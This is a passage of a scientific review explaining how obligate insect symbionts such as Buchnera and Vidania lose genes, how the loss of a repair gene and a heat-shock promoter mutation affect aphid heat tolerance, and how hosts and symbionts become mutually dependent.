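Small deletions can remove the remains of a gene, but they may not be how *Buchnera* lost most of its genes. To investigate this, Moran and Mira (2001), in *The process of genome shrinkage in the obligate symbiont Buchnera aphidicola*, used the family tree of related bacteria to reconstruct the genome of *Buchnera*'s free-living ancestor. The lineage of *Vibrio cholerae* branched off before *Buchnera* and *E. coli* separated, so if *V. cholerae* and *E. coli* share a gene, the ancestor of *Buchnera* probably had it too.

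The reconstructed ancestor had 2,425 genes, a little over half as many as *E. coli* has today. *Buchnera* kept 564 of them, so on this estimate it lost about three quarters of its ancestor's genes. Comparing *Buchnera* directly with *E. coli* makes the loss look larger, because *E. coli* has presumably gained many genes since then.

Moran and Mira then compared gene order. They matched the *Buchnera* genome to the ancestral one in 153 fragments, each with one to 34 surviving genes in their old order. Within these fragments, 503 ancestral genes were missing, and another 1,403 were missing from the gaps between fragments. These counts add up to slightly more than the reconstructed total, but about three quarters of the losses were in the gaps.

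Moran and Mira concluded that *Buchnera* lost many genes in large deletions soon after it became dependent on aphids, because the missing stretches are sometimes long and often contained genes with unrelated functions. If relaxed selection had removed genes one at a time, we would expect the losses to follow function more closely than position. Mira and colleagues estimated that the largest early deletions removed as many as 50 genes. The bacterium could have survived such deletions only early on, when long stretches of its genome contained nothing that it or its host needed. In a modern *Buchnera*, almost any large deletion would remove an essential gene.

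According to this argument, chance also helped determine which genes survived. A gene of modest value could be lost along with its useless neighbours, while a useless gene could last a long time beside an essential one. If a bacterium has two ways of doing a job, losing one by chance makes the other indispensable. Two symbionts could therefore start with the same genes and end up with different sets.

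The large deletions are an inference, because a gap of 40 genes could come from one deletion or several adjacent ones, and today's genome does not show which. "Early" is also vague. It means only that the losses happened after an unknown period of symbiosis and before the surviving aphid lineages split.

In laboratory experiments, bacteria have undergone large deletions and survived. *Chance and necessity* reports on two experimentally evolved lines of *E. coli*. One line lost 38,355 base pairs in 41 deletions, and 93% of that loss came from a single deletion that removed 42 genes. The other line had 62 deletions but lost only 3,106 base pairs. Per generation, the first line lost DNA 831 times as fast as the highest rate reported for *Buchnera*, and the second 67 times as fast. *E. coli* starts with far more genes it can do without, so the difference in rates may be weak evidence of how often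 deletions arise in each bacterium.

Bacteria that entered insects more recently show that many genes also break one at a time. The tsetse fly symbiont *Sodalis glossinidius* has a genome of about 4.2 million base pairs, nearly as large as that of *E. coli*. But *Massive genome erosion and functional adaptations provide insights into the symbiotic lifestyle* (Toh, Weiss and colleagues, 2006) reports that only 51% of it codes for proteins. The genome has 972 pseudogenes and 2,432 protein-coding genes. Mutations have disabled its genes much faster than deletions have removed them.

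*Snapshots of a shrinking partner* compared strains of *Serratia symbiotica*, which lives in some aphids alongside *Buchnera*. One strain can still grow in the laboratory without a host, and its genome is only mildly reduced. Two others have many pseudogenes and mobile elements, pieces of DNA that can copy themselves to new places in the genome. The two most reduced strains share the production of several essential compounds with *Buchnera*. Placing these strains in a sequence assumes they all follow the same path, since nobody has watched one turn into another.

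Mobile elements may help connect gradual damage to large deletions. When a genome contains two copies of the same sequence, such as a mobile element, recombination between the copies can delete everything between them. But in experiments with *Salmonella*, where deletions ranged from 1,000 to 202,000 base pairs, most did not involve repeated DNA.

*Buchnera* continued to lose genes after its early decline. In *Extreme genome reduction in Buchnera spp*, Gil, Sabater-Muñoz and colleagues mapped the genomes from five aphid lineages and found that their sizes differed. Biologists had thought that the genome reached its present size before the living aphid lineages split, because the first genomes they measured were so similar. The smallest genome in the data of Lu and colleagues has about 250 fewer protein-coding genes than the last common ancestor of living *Buchnera*. Comparing that ancestor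 with the earlier one Moran and Mira reconstructed suggests that roughly 1,800 genes had already been lost. This comparison is only approximate because the two ancestral gene counts come from different methods.

Researchers can tell whether a gene was lost before or after *Buchnera* lineages split because gene order in *Buchnera* has changed little. *Tempo and mode of early gene loss in endosymbiotic bacteria from insects* reports that symbionts of the same genus have extremely similar gene orders. If a gene is missing from the same place in every *Buchnera* lineage, their common ancestor had probably already lost it, whereas a gene missing from only one lineage was lost more recently.

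One loss can also lead to others. *Testing the Domino Theory of Gene Loss in Buchnera aphidicola* examines the idea that genes disappear one after another because their products work together. If making a nutrient takes five steps and the gene for the third breaks, the other four genes may no longer be useful. Selection then stops preserving them, even though the host may not supply any of the intermediate products.

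### DNA repair and recombination

Cells continually repair their DNA by correcting copying errors, replacing damaged letters and rejoining broken strands. Moran and Mira identified 13 repair genes that *Buchnera* has lost. The table groups them by function and gives, for each, the number of genes missing from the same stretch of DNA, including the repair gene itself.

| Type of repair | Lost genes | Genes missing from the same stretch |
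|---|---|---|
| Direct reversal of chemical damage | *ada*, *ogt* | 27, 83 |
| Replacement of single damaged letters | *tag*, *mutM* | 30, 1 |
| Correction of mismatched letters | *mutH*, *recJ*, *uvrD* | 8, 6, 12 |
| Recombination | *recA*, *recF*, *recN* | 10, 1, 1 |
| Removal of damage from ultraviolet light | *uvrA*, *uvrB*, *uvrC* | 6, 64, 34 |

Ten of the 13 lost genes lay in stretches from which at least six genes are missing. Some of these ten may have disappeared because of their location, regardless of their value to the bacterium. The other three, *mutM*, *recF* and *recN*, disappeared without their neighbours, so selection must have been too weak to preserve them.

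Selection on repair genes is weak because the harm from losing one comes late. The bacterium may grow normally while its descendants acquire more mutations. In a large population without recombination, harmful mutations reduce average reproduction by a proportion roughly equal to *U*, the number of new harmful mutations per genome in each generation. If *U* is 0.0002, the minimum estimate for *E. coli*, and losing a repair gene raises it tenfold, the loss eventually reduces average reproduction by about 0.2%, far too little for selection to matter within a line of aphids. Selection among aphids could still act against the loss, but only after the extra mutations had begun to harm the aphids.

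Experiments confirm that losing a repair gene can speed up the loss of DNA. Ordinary *Salmonella* lost an average of 0.05 base pairs per generation in the laboratory. A strain with a defective *mutS* gene, which is needed to correct mismatched bases, lost DNA about 50 times as fast. The experiments measured this loss directly, but in a bacterium that normally lives without a permanent host.

The evidence from symbionts is indirect. Boyd and colleagues counted how many genes for recombination, repair and replication each symbiont of lice had kept. Symbionts with fewer of these genes had more changes in their DNA, and the gene count accounted for 79% of the variation in DNA change. The researchers suggest that losing these genes may have accelerated mutation. Rapid mutation could also have caused the losses, since it breaks more genes of every kind, including those for repair. Or both the gene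 loss and the DNA change could reflect how long the lineage has been decaying.

*Baumannia*, one of the two symbionts of sharpshooters, offers a partial test of whether keeping repair genes slows a symbiont's evolution. *Metabolic Complementarity and Genomics of the Dual Bacterial Symbiosis of Sharpshooters* reports that it has lost more genes than some related insect symbionts but kept a fairly complete set of repair genes, the fullest among them. Its DNA has changed less than expected for such a small genome, perhaps because of those repair genes. But repair genes cannot fully explain how fast symbionts evolve, since *Baumannia* still changes far faster than *Sulcia*, the sharpshooters' other symbiont.

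The protein encoded by *recA* repairs a broken DNA strand by finding a matching stretch of DNA and using it as a template. Recombination with DNA from other cells relies on the same process, so a lineage that loses *recA* also loses its main way of reversing earlier damage. This may have made little difference to *Buchnera* at the time, because it already had few opportunities for such exchange.

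The symbionts of deep-sea *Calyptogena* clams are at different stages of losing *recA*. *Loss of genes for DNA recombination and repair in the reductive genome evolution of thioautotrophic symbionts of Calyptogena clams* found that the bacteria of three clam species had apparently intact copies of *recA* and of *mutY*, another repair gene. In three other species, *mutY* was intact, but small mutations had disabled *recA*. In the remaining lineages, both genes had broken down, and deletions had removed most of *recA*.

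Genome decay can also begin before recombination genes such as *recA* fail, though losing them may speed it up. The single-celled alga *Rhopalodia gibba* contains a bacterium that has lost or inactivated many genes. *The cyanobacterial endosymbiont of the unicellular algae Rhopalodia gibba* reports that the bacterium's *recA* and *recF* are both intact, so defects in them don't explain these losses.

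The loss of *recA* may have helped stabilise gene order. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* reports that young symbionts often rearrange their chromosomes, while *Buchnera* strains that separated more than 50 million years ago have nearly the same gene order. Researchers first attributed this stability to the absence of *recA*, since recombination between repeated sequences also moves DNA around. The clam study also suggests that losing *recA* probably stabilised the structure of the symbionts' genomes. Individual genes can still mutate even when their order is stable.

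### The smallest known bacterial genomes

Planthoppers, sap-feeding insects like aphids, show how far this process can go. Their ancestors carried two inherited bacteria, *Sulcia* and *Vidania*, which together made most of the essential amino acids. In *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*, Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 149 planthopper species and compared the gene contents of 63 complete *Sulcia* genomes and 67 complete *Vidania* genomes. They used the insects' family tree to work out which genes the bacteria had about 263 million years ago, when the planthopper lineages began to diverge.

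The ancestral *Sulcia* had at least 164 genes with identifiable functions, and the ancestral *Vidania* had at least 169. Both have since lost genes in many lineages, and Michalik and colleagues found no case of either gaining one. This is strong evidence that gene loss in such bacteria is practically one-way, although the method counts only genes that researchers can recognise.

Two *Vidania* genomes are the smallest known in any bacterium, not counting mitochondria and other cell structures that descend from bacteria. The *Vidania* of a *Saccharosydne* planthopper has 50,141 base pairs and 68 protein-coding genes with known functions. The *Vidania* of *Malenia bosnica* has 52,460 base pairs and 62 such genes. The two insects belong to branches that separated at the start of planthopper evolution, and other members of both branches have larger *Vidania* genomes, so the extreme reduction happened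 twice.

The two bacteria kept almost the same genes. If each had kept a random selection of the 169 ancestral genes, they would share only about 25. Both have the genes for ribosomal RNA, 35 or 38 genes for ribosomal proteins, and 15 other genes for copying and reading genetic information. Of the seven amino acids their ancestor made, each can still make only phenylalanine. Selection must have protected a particular set of genes while the rest disappeared.

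This is compatible with Moran and Mira's view that chance partly determined which genes *Buchnera* kept. A free-living ancestor with more than 2,000 genes could have lost many different sets of a few hundred and survived. But the ancestral *Vidania* had already lost nearly every gene it could do without, and both of its later reductions took place in planthoppers with broadly similar needs.

The ability to make phenylalanine may have survived because insects turn phenylalanine into tyrosine, which they need to harden and darken their outer covering. A third planthopper, *Meenoplus skotinophilus*, lives in caves, and its *Vidania* is the only one in the study that has lost this ability. Michalik and colleagues suspect that a cave insect has less need for a hard, dark covering, which is a plausible guess based on one species.

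*Vidania* bacteria have lost genes even for basic cell functions. *E. coli* uses more than 30 genes to copy its DNA, and the *Vidania* genomes keep only two to eight of these. The two smallest genomes also lack all the genes for a group of enzymes that every cell needs to build proteins. The bacteria still make proteins, so the host probably supplies these enzymes. Michalik and colleagues inferred this from the missing genes and did not observe host proteins entering the bacteria.

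### Why the sharpest losses come with other changes

In most planthopper lineages, symbionts have lost genes gradually, and some have lost less than 5% of their ancestral genes. *Vidania* lost far more on a few branches of the tree, including 49 genes on the branch leading to *Saccharosydne* and 40 in the common ancestor of the family Derbidae, to which *Malenia bosnica* belongs. In four of the five lineages with the largest losses, *Sulcia* had disappeared.

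By this stage, most of the remaining genes are ones that the insect or the bacterium needs, and selection among hosts protects them. A sudden series of losses therefore suggests that the lost genes had become unnecessary. Another microbe may have started to provide the same nutrients, the insect may have changed its diet, or it may have acquired the genes itself. Michalik and colleagues found evidence for the first two.

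The clearest explanation for the gene losses in the smallest *Vidania* genomes is that the host insects carry additional bacteria. *Saccharosydne* also carries *Tokpelaia*, and *Malenia bosnica* carries *Sphingomonas*. Both bacteria have largely complete sets of genes for making amino acids. Young planthoppers of the families Derbidae and Achilidae feed on fungi, which probably changes the nutrients they need from their bacteria. Other groups with unusual losses live with ants or, like *Meenoplus*, in caves.

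For many of the insects, though, the study found no replacement for a large share of the lost genes. In *Meenoplus*, nine amino acid pathways were missing, and none of their genes turned up elsewhere in the DNA from its abdomen. Other microbes could have lived in unsampled parts of the insect or been too rare to detect.

The order of events is also uncertain. A new microbe could have arrived first and relaxed selection on *Vidania*, or *Vidania* could already have been failing, and insects that picked up a more capable microbe could have outcompeted the rest. Either sequence would leave the same pattern in living species. Michalik and colleagues say they would need samples from many more closely related planthoppers to establish which changes came first.

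### Could losing genes be an advantage?

Selection could also favour gene loss, rather than just fail to prevent it. One proposal, known as streamlining, is that bacteria with less DNA reproduce faster because a smaller genome takes less time and material to copy. Another is the Black Queen hypothesis, named after the queen of spades, which players of the card game Hearts try not to hold. It proposes that when neighbours supply a useful product, a cell that stops making it saves resources and still gets the benefit. Cells that have lost the ability then depend on neighbours that still have it.

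Streamlining seems to explain the small genomes of some free-living bacteria. *Pelagibacter ubique*, which is abundant in seawater, has only about a fifth as much DNA as *E. coli*. *Efforts to Minimise the Bacterial Genome as a Free-Living Growing System* notes that *P. ubique* can grow quickly and has few pseudogenes or mobile elements. Its small genome looks efficient, whereas the *Sodalis* genome is large and full of broken genes.

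Mira and colleagues tested whether streamlining could explain *Buchnera*'s small genome. If selection favoured less DNA as such, the mostly useless stretches between genes should have shrunk too. Across 194 stretches that lie between the same two genes in both species, the average length was 31.7 base pairs in *Buchnera* and 30.8 in *E. coli*. Stretches where *Buchnera* had lost genes were more than three times as long as those where it had lost none, probably because they still contained remnants of the old genes.

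They also found no relationship between genome size and the speed of cell division in 22 species of laboratory-grown bacteria. Deleting three base pairs shortens a bacterial genome by about one part in a million, and selection could hardly act on so small a reduction in any symbiont population. All this is strong evidence against streamlining as the cause of small symbiont genomes.

It bears less on the Black Queen hypothesis, because most of the burden of a gene may come from making its protein rather than copying its DNA. *Selection-Driven Gene Loss in Bacteria* (Koskiniemi, Sun and colleagues, 2012) provides the best evidence that losing unneeded genes can benefit bacteria. The researchers measured how several spontaneous deletions affected the growth of *Salmonella*, and about a quarter were beneficial in at least one set of conditions. They also grew normal *Salmonella* for 1,000 generations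 in a medium rich in nutrients. Some deletions spread through the whole population, and when the researchers recreated these in the original strain, it grew substantially better. Like a host cell, a rich medium supplies much of what a bacterium would otherwise have to make.

How much such an advantage would matter inside an insect depends partly on population size. Under the fixation formula used earlier for harmful mutations, a deletion that increases reproduction by 1% is about 20 times as likely to become fixed as a neutral one when the effective population size is 1,000, but only about 15% more likely when it is 15. Small populations therefore weaken selection for modest savings as well as selection against harmful mutations. Larger savings could still spread, since Perreau and colleagues found fitness differences of up to 0.5 between *Buchnera* variants within aphids.

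The planthopper results fit both explanations. *Vidania* may have lost its amino acid genes because losing them saved energy, or because selection no longer removed the mutants once another microbe made the amino acids. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare bacteria with and without these genes in the same kind of host. The loss of repair genes is harder to explain as a way of saving energy, unless the host supplies repair proteins. Drift and relaxed selection probably account for most of the decay in old symbionts, with selection favouring some losses.

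A small genome does not necessarily indicate harm, and bacteria can sometimes recover from the harm that gene loss causes. *Coordinated Changes in Mutation and Growth Rates Induced by Genome Reduction* describes a strain of *E. coli* from which researchers had removed about a fifth of the genome. They transferred part of the population to fresh medium every day, so the fastest-growing cells could take over. After about 400 generations, the strain's fitness had risen 1.3-fold and its mutation rate had fallen to about a tenth of its earlier level. The missing DNA had not come back, so the improvement came from changes to the remaining genes. *Buchnera* is much less likely to recover this way, because its repeated bottlenecks weaken selection for better variants.

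## Reduced tolerance of heat and changes in diet

A small genome does *Buchnera* little harm while conditions inside the aphid stay the same. To see what the bacterium has lost, researchers change those conditions and count the genes that still respond to stress, or find the temperatures at which bacterium and host can no longer reproduce. For diet, they mostly use the genome to identify which nutrients the bacterium can no longer make.

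*Buchnera*'s response to heat is small. *Aphid Thermal Tolerance Is Governed by a Point Mutation in Bacterial Symbionts* (Dunbar, Wilson and colleagues, 2007) cites a study of all the genes in the *Buchnera* of another aphid, *Schizaphis graminum*. Only five heat-shock genes, controlled by four DNA switches, became more active in heat. Many other genes that bacteria normally turn up in heat were highly active all the time.

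Some of these genes encode chaperones, proteins that help other proteins fold or keep misfolded ones from clumping. Heat disrupts the shape of proteins, so most organisms make more chaperones when they get hot. *Buchnera* makes large amounts of the chaperone GroEL even in mild conditions. According to Bennett and Moran, its normal GroEL level matches that of *E. coli* in extreme heat.

In *When obligate partners melt down*, Moran (2016) interprets *Buchnera*'s constant, high production of GroEL as compensation for harmful mutations that have made its proteins less stable. This production uses energy and probably leaves little reserve. *E. coli* can respond to heat by raising GroEL far above its usual level, but *Buchnera* already makes as much as *E. coli* would in an emergency, and it is less clear how much more it could make.

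### A missing letter in a heat-shock gene

The gene *ibpA*, which encodes a small chaperone, still responds strongly to heat. Studies of *E. coli* suggest that this protein holds misfolded proteins apart until other chaperones can refold them. Dunbar and colleagues measured gene activity in three laboratory lines of pea aphids after a few hours at about 35 °C. In two lines, *ibpA* activity rose 25- to 42-fold. In the third it did not rise significantly, although that line had separated from one of the others only five years earlier.

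The cause was a single missing DNA letter, or base, in the promoter, the stretch where the cell's machinery attaches to start reading a gene. In heat, a helper protein guides the machinery to the promoter by binding two short sequences, which have to be the right distance apart. *Buchnera* normally has 13 bases between them, including a run of 11 adenines. The unresponsive line had only ten adenines, which reduced the gap to 12. Similar promoters in *E. coli* have gaps of 13 to 15 bases and respond most strongly at 14, so a gap of 12 should work badly or not at all.

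Two other heat-shock genes responded normally in the mutant. An unpublished scan of the whole *Buchnera* genome found no other difference between the two closely related lines, so the missing letter almost certainly explains the lost response.

To test how the mutation affected aphids, Dunbar and colleagues kept juveniles at about 35 °C for four hours on the second day after birth, then returned them to 20 °C. This imitates a fall from a plant onto sunlit ground, where air within a few millimetres of the surface can be 5 to 25 °C warmer than around the leaves. The table compares aphids carrying normal and mutant *Buchnera*. In it, the number of *Buchnera* genome copies indicates how many bacteria are present.

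| | Normal *Buchnera* | Mutant *Buchnera* |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction after heat | Almost all aphids reproduced | Most aphids had no young |
| *Buchnera* genome copies after heat | About 520,000 | About 930 |
| Copies as a share of those in unheated aphids | About 30% | Less than 0.1% |
| Adult weight, heated and unheated | 2.38 mg and 2.97 mg | 1.05 mg and 2.74 mg |

Even the aphids that reproduced with mutant bacteria had young at a much lower rate than those with normal bacteria. In an experiment at temperatures from 15 to 38 °C, a highly significant difference appeared only at 35 and 38 °C. The mutation therefore lowers the highest temperature an aphid can tolerate but has little effect on how it copes with ordinary warmth.

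Normal *Buchnera* is also sensitive to heat and lost about 70% of its genome copies after the same four hours. *No Evidence of Bacterial Symbionts Influencing Host Specificity in Aphis gossypii Glover* found a similar decline in the cotton aphid, where *Buchnera* was most abundant at 25 °C and fell to a tenth of that level above 30 °C.

Some pea aphids also carry optional bacteria that can protect them from heat, such as *Serratia symbiotica*. In Dunbar and colleagues' experiments, the mutation was harmful whether or not *Serratia* was present. *Frequent Drivers, Occasional Passengers* notes that these optional bacteria rarely occur alongside the mutant *Buchnera*, so the aphids that most need this protection usually lack it.

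### Why the mutation spreads in cool conditions

The mutation spread in two separate laboratory lines, in 2001 and 2005, although one this harmful should be rare. It took over one line completely and nearly took over the other. Dunbar and colleagues had kept both lines at a constant 20 °C. They also found the mutation in 13% of their field samples. *When Bacteria Lose a Single DNA Base, Aphids Suffer* (Hoff 2007) gives frequencies of 21% in Wisconsin and 13% in New York. None of the samples from Arizona or Utah had it, as one might expect in hotter places, though there were only 88 field samples in all.

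The mutation may spread because it helps aphids reproduce at cool temperatures. In experiments at 15 and 20 °C, aphids with mutant *Buchnera* produced young at a higher rate than those with normal *Buchnera*. At 15 °C, most also began reproducing within 48 hours of becoming adults, while most aphids with normal *Buchnera* took longer.

The mutant makes less of the IbpA protein at every temperature, which may explain the benefit. A closely related protein seems to slow the growth of *E. coli* when the cells have too much of it and are not under heat stress. Dunbar and colleagues suggest that these proteins bind to parts of the cell that are working properly and interfere with them.

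The evidence for an advantage in the cold is weaker than the evidence for harm in the heat. A small earlier experiment found no difference at 20 °C. The later experiment compared only one line of each type, and the two lines had different histories. The line with normal bacteria had once carried *Serratia*, which the researchers removed by keeping the line at 30 °C for five days. They then raised both lines at 20 °C for at least four generations before the test, which should have reduced any lasting effect.

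The speed at which the mutation spread is separate evidence of an advantage. Mutations with no effect take over a population at the same rate as they arise. Dunbar and colleagues observed two takeovers in about 200 aphid generations, or roughly one for every 800 divisions of *Buchnera*. If the mutation had no effect, it would have to arise at about a thousand times the rate typically estimated for a single DNA site.

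Runs of the same letter are prone to copying errors, and *Buchnera* lacks several repair genes, so some of this excess could be real. But *Dynamics of a recurrent Buchnera mutation that affects thermal tolerance* calculated a fixation rate of 1.4 per 1,000 *Buchnera* replications. That is still much higher than an earlier estimate of how often such runs lose a letter, so selection in cool conditions is the better explanation.

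The field frequencies also suggest that the mutation is sometimes useful. If it were always harmful and persisted only because new copies kept arising, its frequency would settle at about

*μ*/*s*

where *μ* is the rate at which it arises per aphid generation and *s* is the proportion by which it reduces reproduction. If *s* were 0.1, a frequency of 10% would require *μ* to be 0.01, meaning that one in every hundred aphid lines acquired the mutation in each generation. Dunbar and colleagues considered that implausibly high.

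A simple calculation shows how a mutation can be beneficial for a long time and then become harmful. Suppose aphids with mutant *Buchnera* have 10% more young than normal aphids in each cool generation, but only 5% as many when a heatwave strikes the whole population. One heatwave then cancels the gains of about 31 cool generations, which take roughly a year if each generation lasts 12 days, as in the laboratory cultures. Without a heatwave, the mutant would go from 1% to 99% of the population in about 96 generations, or a little over three years.

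Heat that affects only a few individuals matters less. Using the same figures, and assuming that heat does not harm normal aphids, the mutant still has the advantage if fewer than about one in ten juveniles overheat in each generation. Ordinary falls onto hot soil may therefore not be enough to preserve the heat response. Selection depends on current conditions, so a long cool period can remove a protection that the aphids will need later.

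If some aphids still carry normal *Buchnera* when the heat arrives, their descendants can replace the rest. If none do, recovery depends on a new mutation that restores the missing letter. Such a mutation may be more likely than most reversals. Dunbar and colleagues found a run of adenines in this promoter in all six aphid species they examined, although the DNA around it had changed almost beyond recognition. They speculated that selection had preserved the run because it can easily lose and regain a letter, which would let aphids adapt to cooler or warmer conditions. A bacterium that has lost a whole gene cannot regain it this way.

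### Replacing the bacteria

The lines that Dunbar and colleagues compared all descended from one female, but the aphids' own genomes had also had several years to change. A more direct test would be to put different bacteria into the same aphid line. This is difficult because aphids need *Buchnera* to reproduce and inherit it only from their mothers.

*Experimental replacement of an obligate insect symbiont* (Moran and Yun, 2015) reports a way to replace *Buchnera*. *Always and Forever*, a UT Austin article about the work, explains that researchers in Japan had recently discovered how *Buchnera* reaches the embryo. Some of the mother's bacteria leave her cells and float in her body before entering the embryo's cells. During this period, injected bacteria have a chance to enter the embryo's cells too.

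Moran and Yun started with a line of pea aphids whose *Buchnera* had the heat-sensitive version of *ibpA*. They used heat to reduce the number of these bacteria, then injected heat-tolerant *Buchnera* from another line into the aphids' body cavities. The injected bacteria colonised most of the embryos. In some of the young, they completely replaced the original bacteria. Others had a mixture, and further heat removed the heat-sensitive bacteria.

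Later generations inherited the new *Buchnera* and tolerated heat much better than aphids of the same line with the original bacteria. The aphids had the same genotype, so the difference must have come from the bacteria. But the donor *Buchnera* differed in more than the *ibpA* promoter, so this experiment alone does not show that the missing DNA letter was responsible. The evidence for that comes from the earlier comparison of nearly identical *Buchnera*.

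Evidence from other insects suggests that the problem extends beyond one mutation in one species. In *Obligate bacterial endosymbionts limit thermal tolerance of insect host species*, Zhang, Leonard and colleagues (2019) compared aphid species and found that *Buchnera* numbers dropped rapidly after heat exposure in the heat-sensitive species. Some aphids live in the tropics, though, so dependence on *Buchnera* does not confine every species to cool places. Bennett and Moran report that the heat sensitivity of *Blochmannia*, a symbiont of carpenter ants, also limits its hosts.

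*Bacterial Symbionts Confer Thermal Tolerance to Cereal Aphids* found that, in two species, aphids with more symbionts could withstand higher temperatures. Despite the title, this is only a correlation. More bacteria might help an aphid withstand heat, or aphids that withstand heat for other reasons might keep more of their bacteria.

### How a rich diet can narrow later choices

A lineage can also lose the ability to live on some of its former foods. If a group of aphids moves to a plant whose sap is rich in an amino acid that *Buchnera* normally makes, selection on the genes for making it weakens, and the bacteria may lose them. The aphids then need to get the amino acid from their food, and they will not get enough if they return to a plant with poorer sap. *Buchnera* cannot recover the lost genes from other bacteria.

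Bennett and Moran's best example is aphids that live in galls, swellings that the insects cause on plants. The *Buchnera* of some of these aphids has lost the pathways for making certain nutrients, probably because the sap in a gall is richer than ordinary sap. The planthoppers that feed on fungi when young may be another case, as their bacteria have lost unusually many genes.

Researchers have documented the loss of the genes well in both groups, but they have only inferred that a richer diet came first. They could test whether the insects now depend on a richer diet by raising them on artificial food with and without the nutrient. If the insects survived only with the nutrient, this would show that they need it in their food.

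Bennett and Moran point out that symbionts are still losing genes for making nutrients in every group where researchers have compared enough genomes. They expect these losses to narrow the range of foods suitable for the hosts. The cotton aphid study reduced the number of *Buchnera* with heat and antibiotics, and found no evidence that the symbionts determined which plants the aphids could use. But it did not remove particular genes, so it doesn't rule out that gene loss could narrow a host's diet.

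### Whether dependence raises the risk of extinction

An insect that can use fewer foods and tolerates a narrower range of temperatures will probably live in fewer places and have a smaller population. A smaller host population also reduces the effective population size of its bacteria, which lets more harmful mutations become fixed. Bennett and Moran suggest this cycle could drive some hosts to extinction, particularly if the climate or the available plants change.

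They present this as a prediction. They also note that most obligate partnerships in insects are millions of years old, so new species must often have formed faster than old ones died out. Blood-feeding insects with obligate symbionts have relatively few species, but this could be because they form new species slowly rather than because they often go extinct.

A proper test would compare extinction rates in similar insects with and without obligate symbionts, but biologists lack good species counts and complete family trees for many groups. Insect fossils millions of years old also contain no readable bacterial DNA, so researchers cannot check whether the lineages that died out had the symbionts with the most decayed genomes.

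## How host and symbiont come to depend on each other

Aphids have come to need *Buchnera* for their own development as well as for the nutrients it makes. Bennett and Moran report that females that lose the bacterium to heat, antibiotics or old age have few or no young, even on an adequate diet. Embryos usually stop developing if *Buchnera* fails to colonise them.

Bennett and Moran attribute this extra need to the bacterium's constant presence. An aphid mutation might make embryos rely on some substance that *Buchnera* happens to release. The mutation does no harm while every embryo contains *Buchnera*, so selection does not remove it. Over tens of millions of years, many such mutations can become fixed, and each one makes it harder for an aphid to live without the bacterium.

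### Decay and compensation

This is part of a larger process that Bennett and Moran call an evolutionary "rabbit hole". Harmful mutations become fixed in the symbiont by chance. Because the host cannot do without the symbiont, selection favours host mutations that make up for the damage, a process called host compensation. Once the host does some of the symbiont's work, selection stops preserving the symbiont's own genes for that work, so more of them disappear and the host has more to make up for.

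Each round removes something the symbiont would need to live alone and gives the host another trait that is useful only with the symbiont inside it. Eventually the partners are in a dependency trap, where each has lost what it would need to leave, even if the partnership no longer benefits it. Partners rarely escape, though the leafhoppers that switched from sap to the contents of leaf cells may have done so.

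In mealybugs and psyllids, two other groups of sap-feeding insects, the symbionts have lost most of the genes for building the cell envelope, the membranes and wall that enclose a bacterium. The insects compensate with genes in their own genomes that serve these functions and are highly active in the bacteriocytes. Some of these genes came from other bacteria. Animal cells have no bacterial wall, so the genes are probably useful to the insect only for maintaining its symbionts.

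Aphids have similar adaptations. In their bacteriocytes, a protein that carries amino acids across membranes has changed so that it slows *Buchnera*'s production of amino acids when enough have built up. Aphids also make a protein from a gene that came from a bacterium other than *Buchnera*, and this protein ends up inside *Buchnera* cells. Its function was still unknown when Bennett and Moran wrote in 2015.

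These examples show that hosts compensate, but not that compensation led to further losses in the symbiont. As evidence that it did, Bennett and Moran compare symbionts with disease-causing bacteria that also live only in hosts. Both groups lose genes, but obligate symbionts lose far more. Hosts do not evolve to keep pathogens alive, so pathogens have to remain able to survive without their help. The comparison supports the theory, but pathogens also need genes for invading new hosts and resisting their defences, which an inherited symbiont can do without. A better test would use insect family trees to work out whether the host genes appeared before or after the symbionts lost theirs.

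A host may also lose some of its defences as it adapts to a symbiont. Aphids lack many of the genes that other insects use against Gram-negative bacteria, the large group that includes *Buchnera*. The missing genes include those for a signalling pathway called IMD, for proteins that detect bacterial cell walls, and for antimicrobial peptides. *Buchnera* cells activate the IMD pathway in other insects, so losing the pathway may have helped aphids house *Buchnera*. Aphids are also susceptible to bacterial infections, especially when poorly fed.

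The immune genes could instead have disappeared because other bacteria took over the aphids' defence. Some aphids carry bacteria that protect them from parasites, which would weaken selection on the insects' own immunity. *Harnessing the Power of Defensive Microbes* calls this idea speculation that needs testing, but mentions a possible parallel in *Trachymyrmex* ants. Populations of these ants that carry antibiotic-producing bacteria clean much less than populations without them.

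In Bennett and Moran's theory, damage comes from selfish mutants as well as from drift. These mutants spread by dividing faster at the host's expense, which also creates selection for host countermeasures. Aphid females lose bacteriocytes during their lives, and Bennett and Moran speculate that the aphids may preferentially lose those whose bacteria supply too little. Nobody had yet demonstrated such policing in an insect.

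*Buchnera* has also changed in ways that help the aphid. It carries extra copies of some amino acid genes on plasmids, small pieces of DNA separate from the main chromosome. These copies can increase production of the amino acids the aphid lacks. The theory implies that harmful changes keep arising and that hosts have to keep adapting to them, but not that every change in a symbiont is harmful.

If hosts adapt to the particular defects of their own symbionts, a host should do worse with a related species' symbiont. *Fidelity in co-diversified symbiosis* (2026) tested this in tortoise beetles, which depend on the bacterium *Stammera capleta* to digest their food. Mothers leave the bacteria in small spheres on their eggs. Larvae rarely survive without these spheres, but replacing them restores the partnership, so researchers could substitute bacteria from other beetle species. Some foreign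 bacteria restored survival completely and others only partly, depending on how far they had diverged genetically. The beetles therefore need a symbiont of this kind, but not always their own species' symbiont.

### Dependence through selection

The rabbit hole theory describes symbionts that hosts already inherit. Brockhurst, Cameron and Beckerman (2024), in *Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis*, argue that selection may cause bacteria to start losing the ability to live alone before that stage. A mutation that helps a bacterium inside a host may directly harm it outside, and selection inside the host will spread that mutation much faster than unused genes decay by chance.

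Researchers repeatedly passed *Vibrio fischeri*, the light-producing bacterium of squid, through a kind of squid it did not normally inhabit. The bacteria adapted through mutations in a single regulatory gene, *binK*. The mutants were better at colonising the squid and evading its immune system, but did worse outside the squid. *V. fischeri* was already adapted to life in squid, so the experiment may have missed the changes a bacterium needs when it enters a host for the first time.

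Brockhurst and colleagues expect both processes to contribute, with trade-offs more important early on and decay more important later. Trade-offs should also produce more repeatable results, because selection favors the same useful mutations in separate populations. In partnerships as old as that of aphids and *Buchnera*, later decay has probably erased most signs of the early changes.

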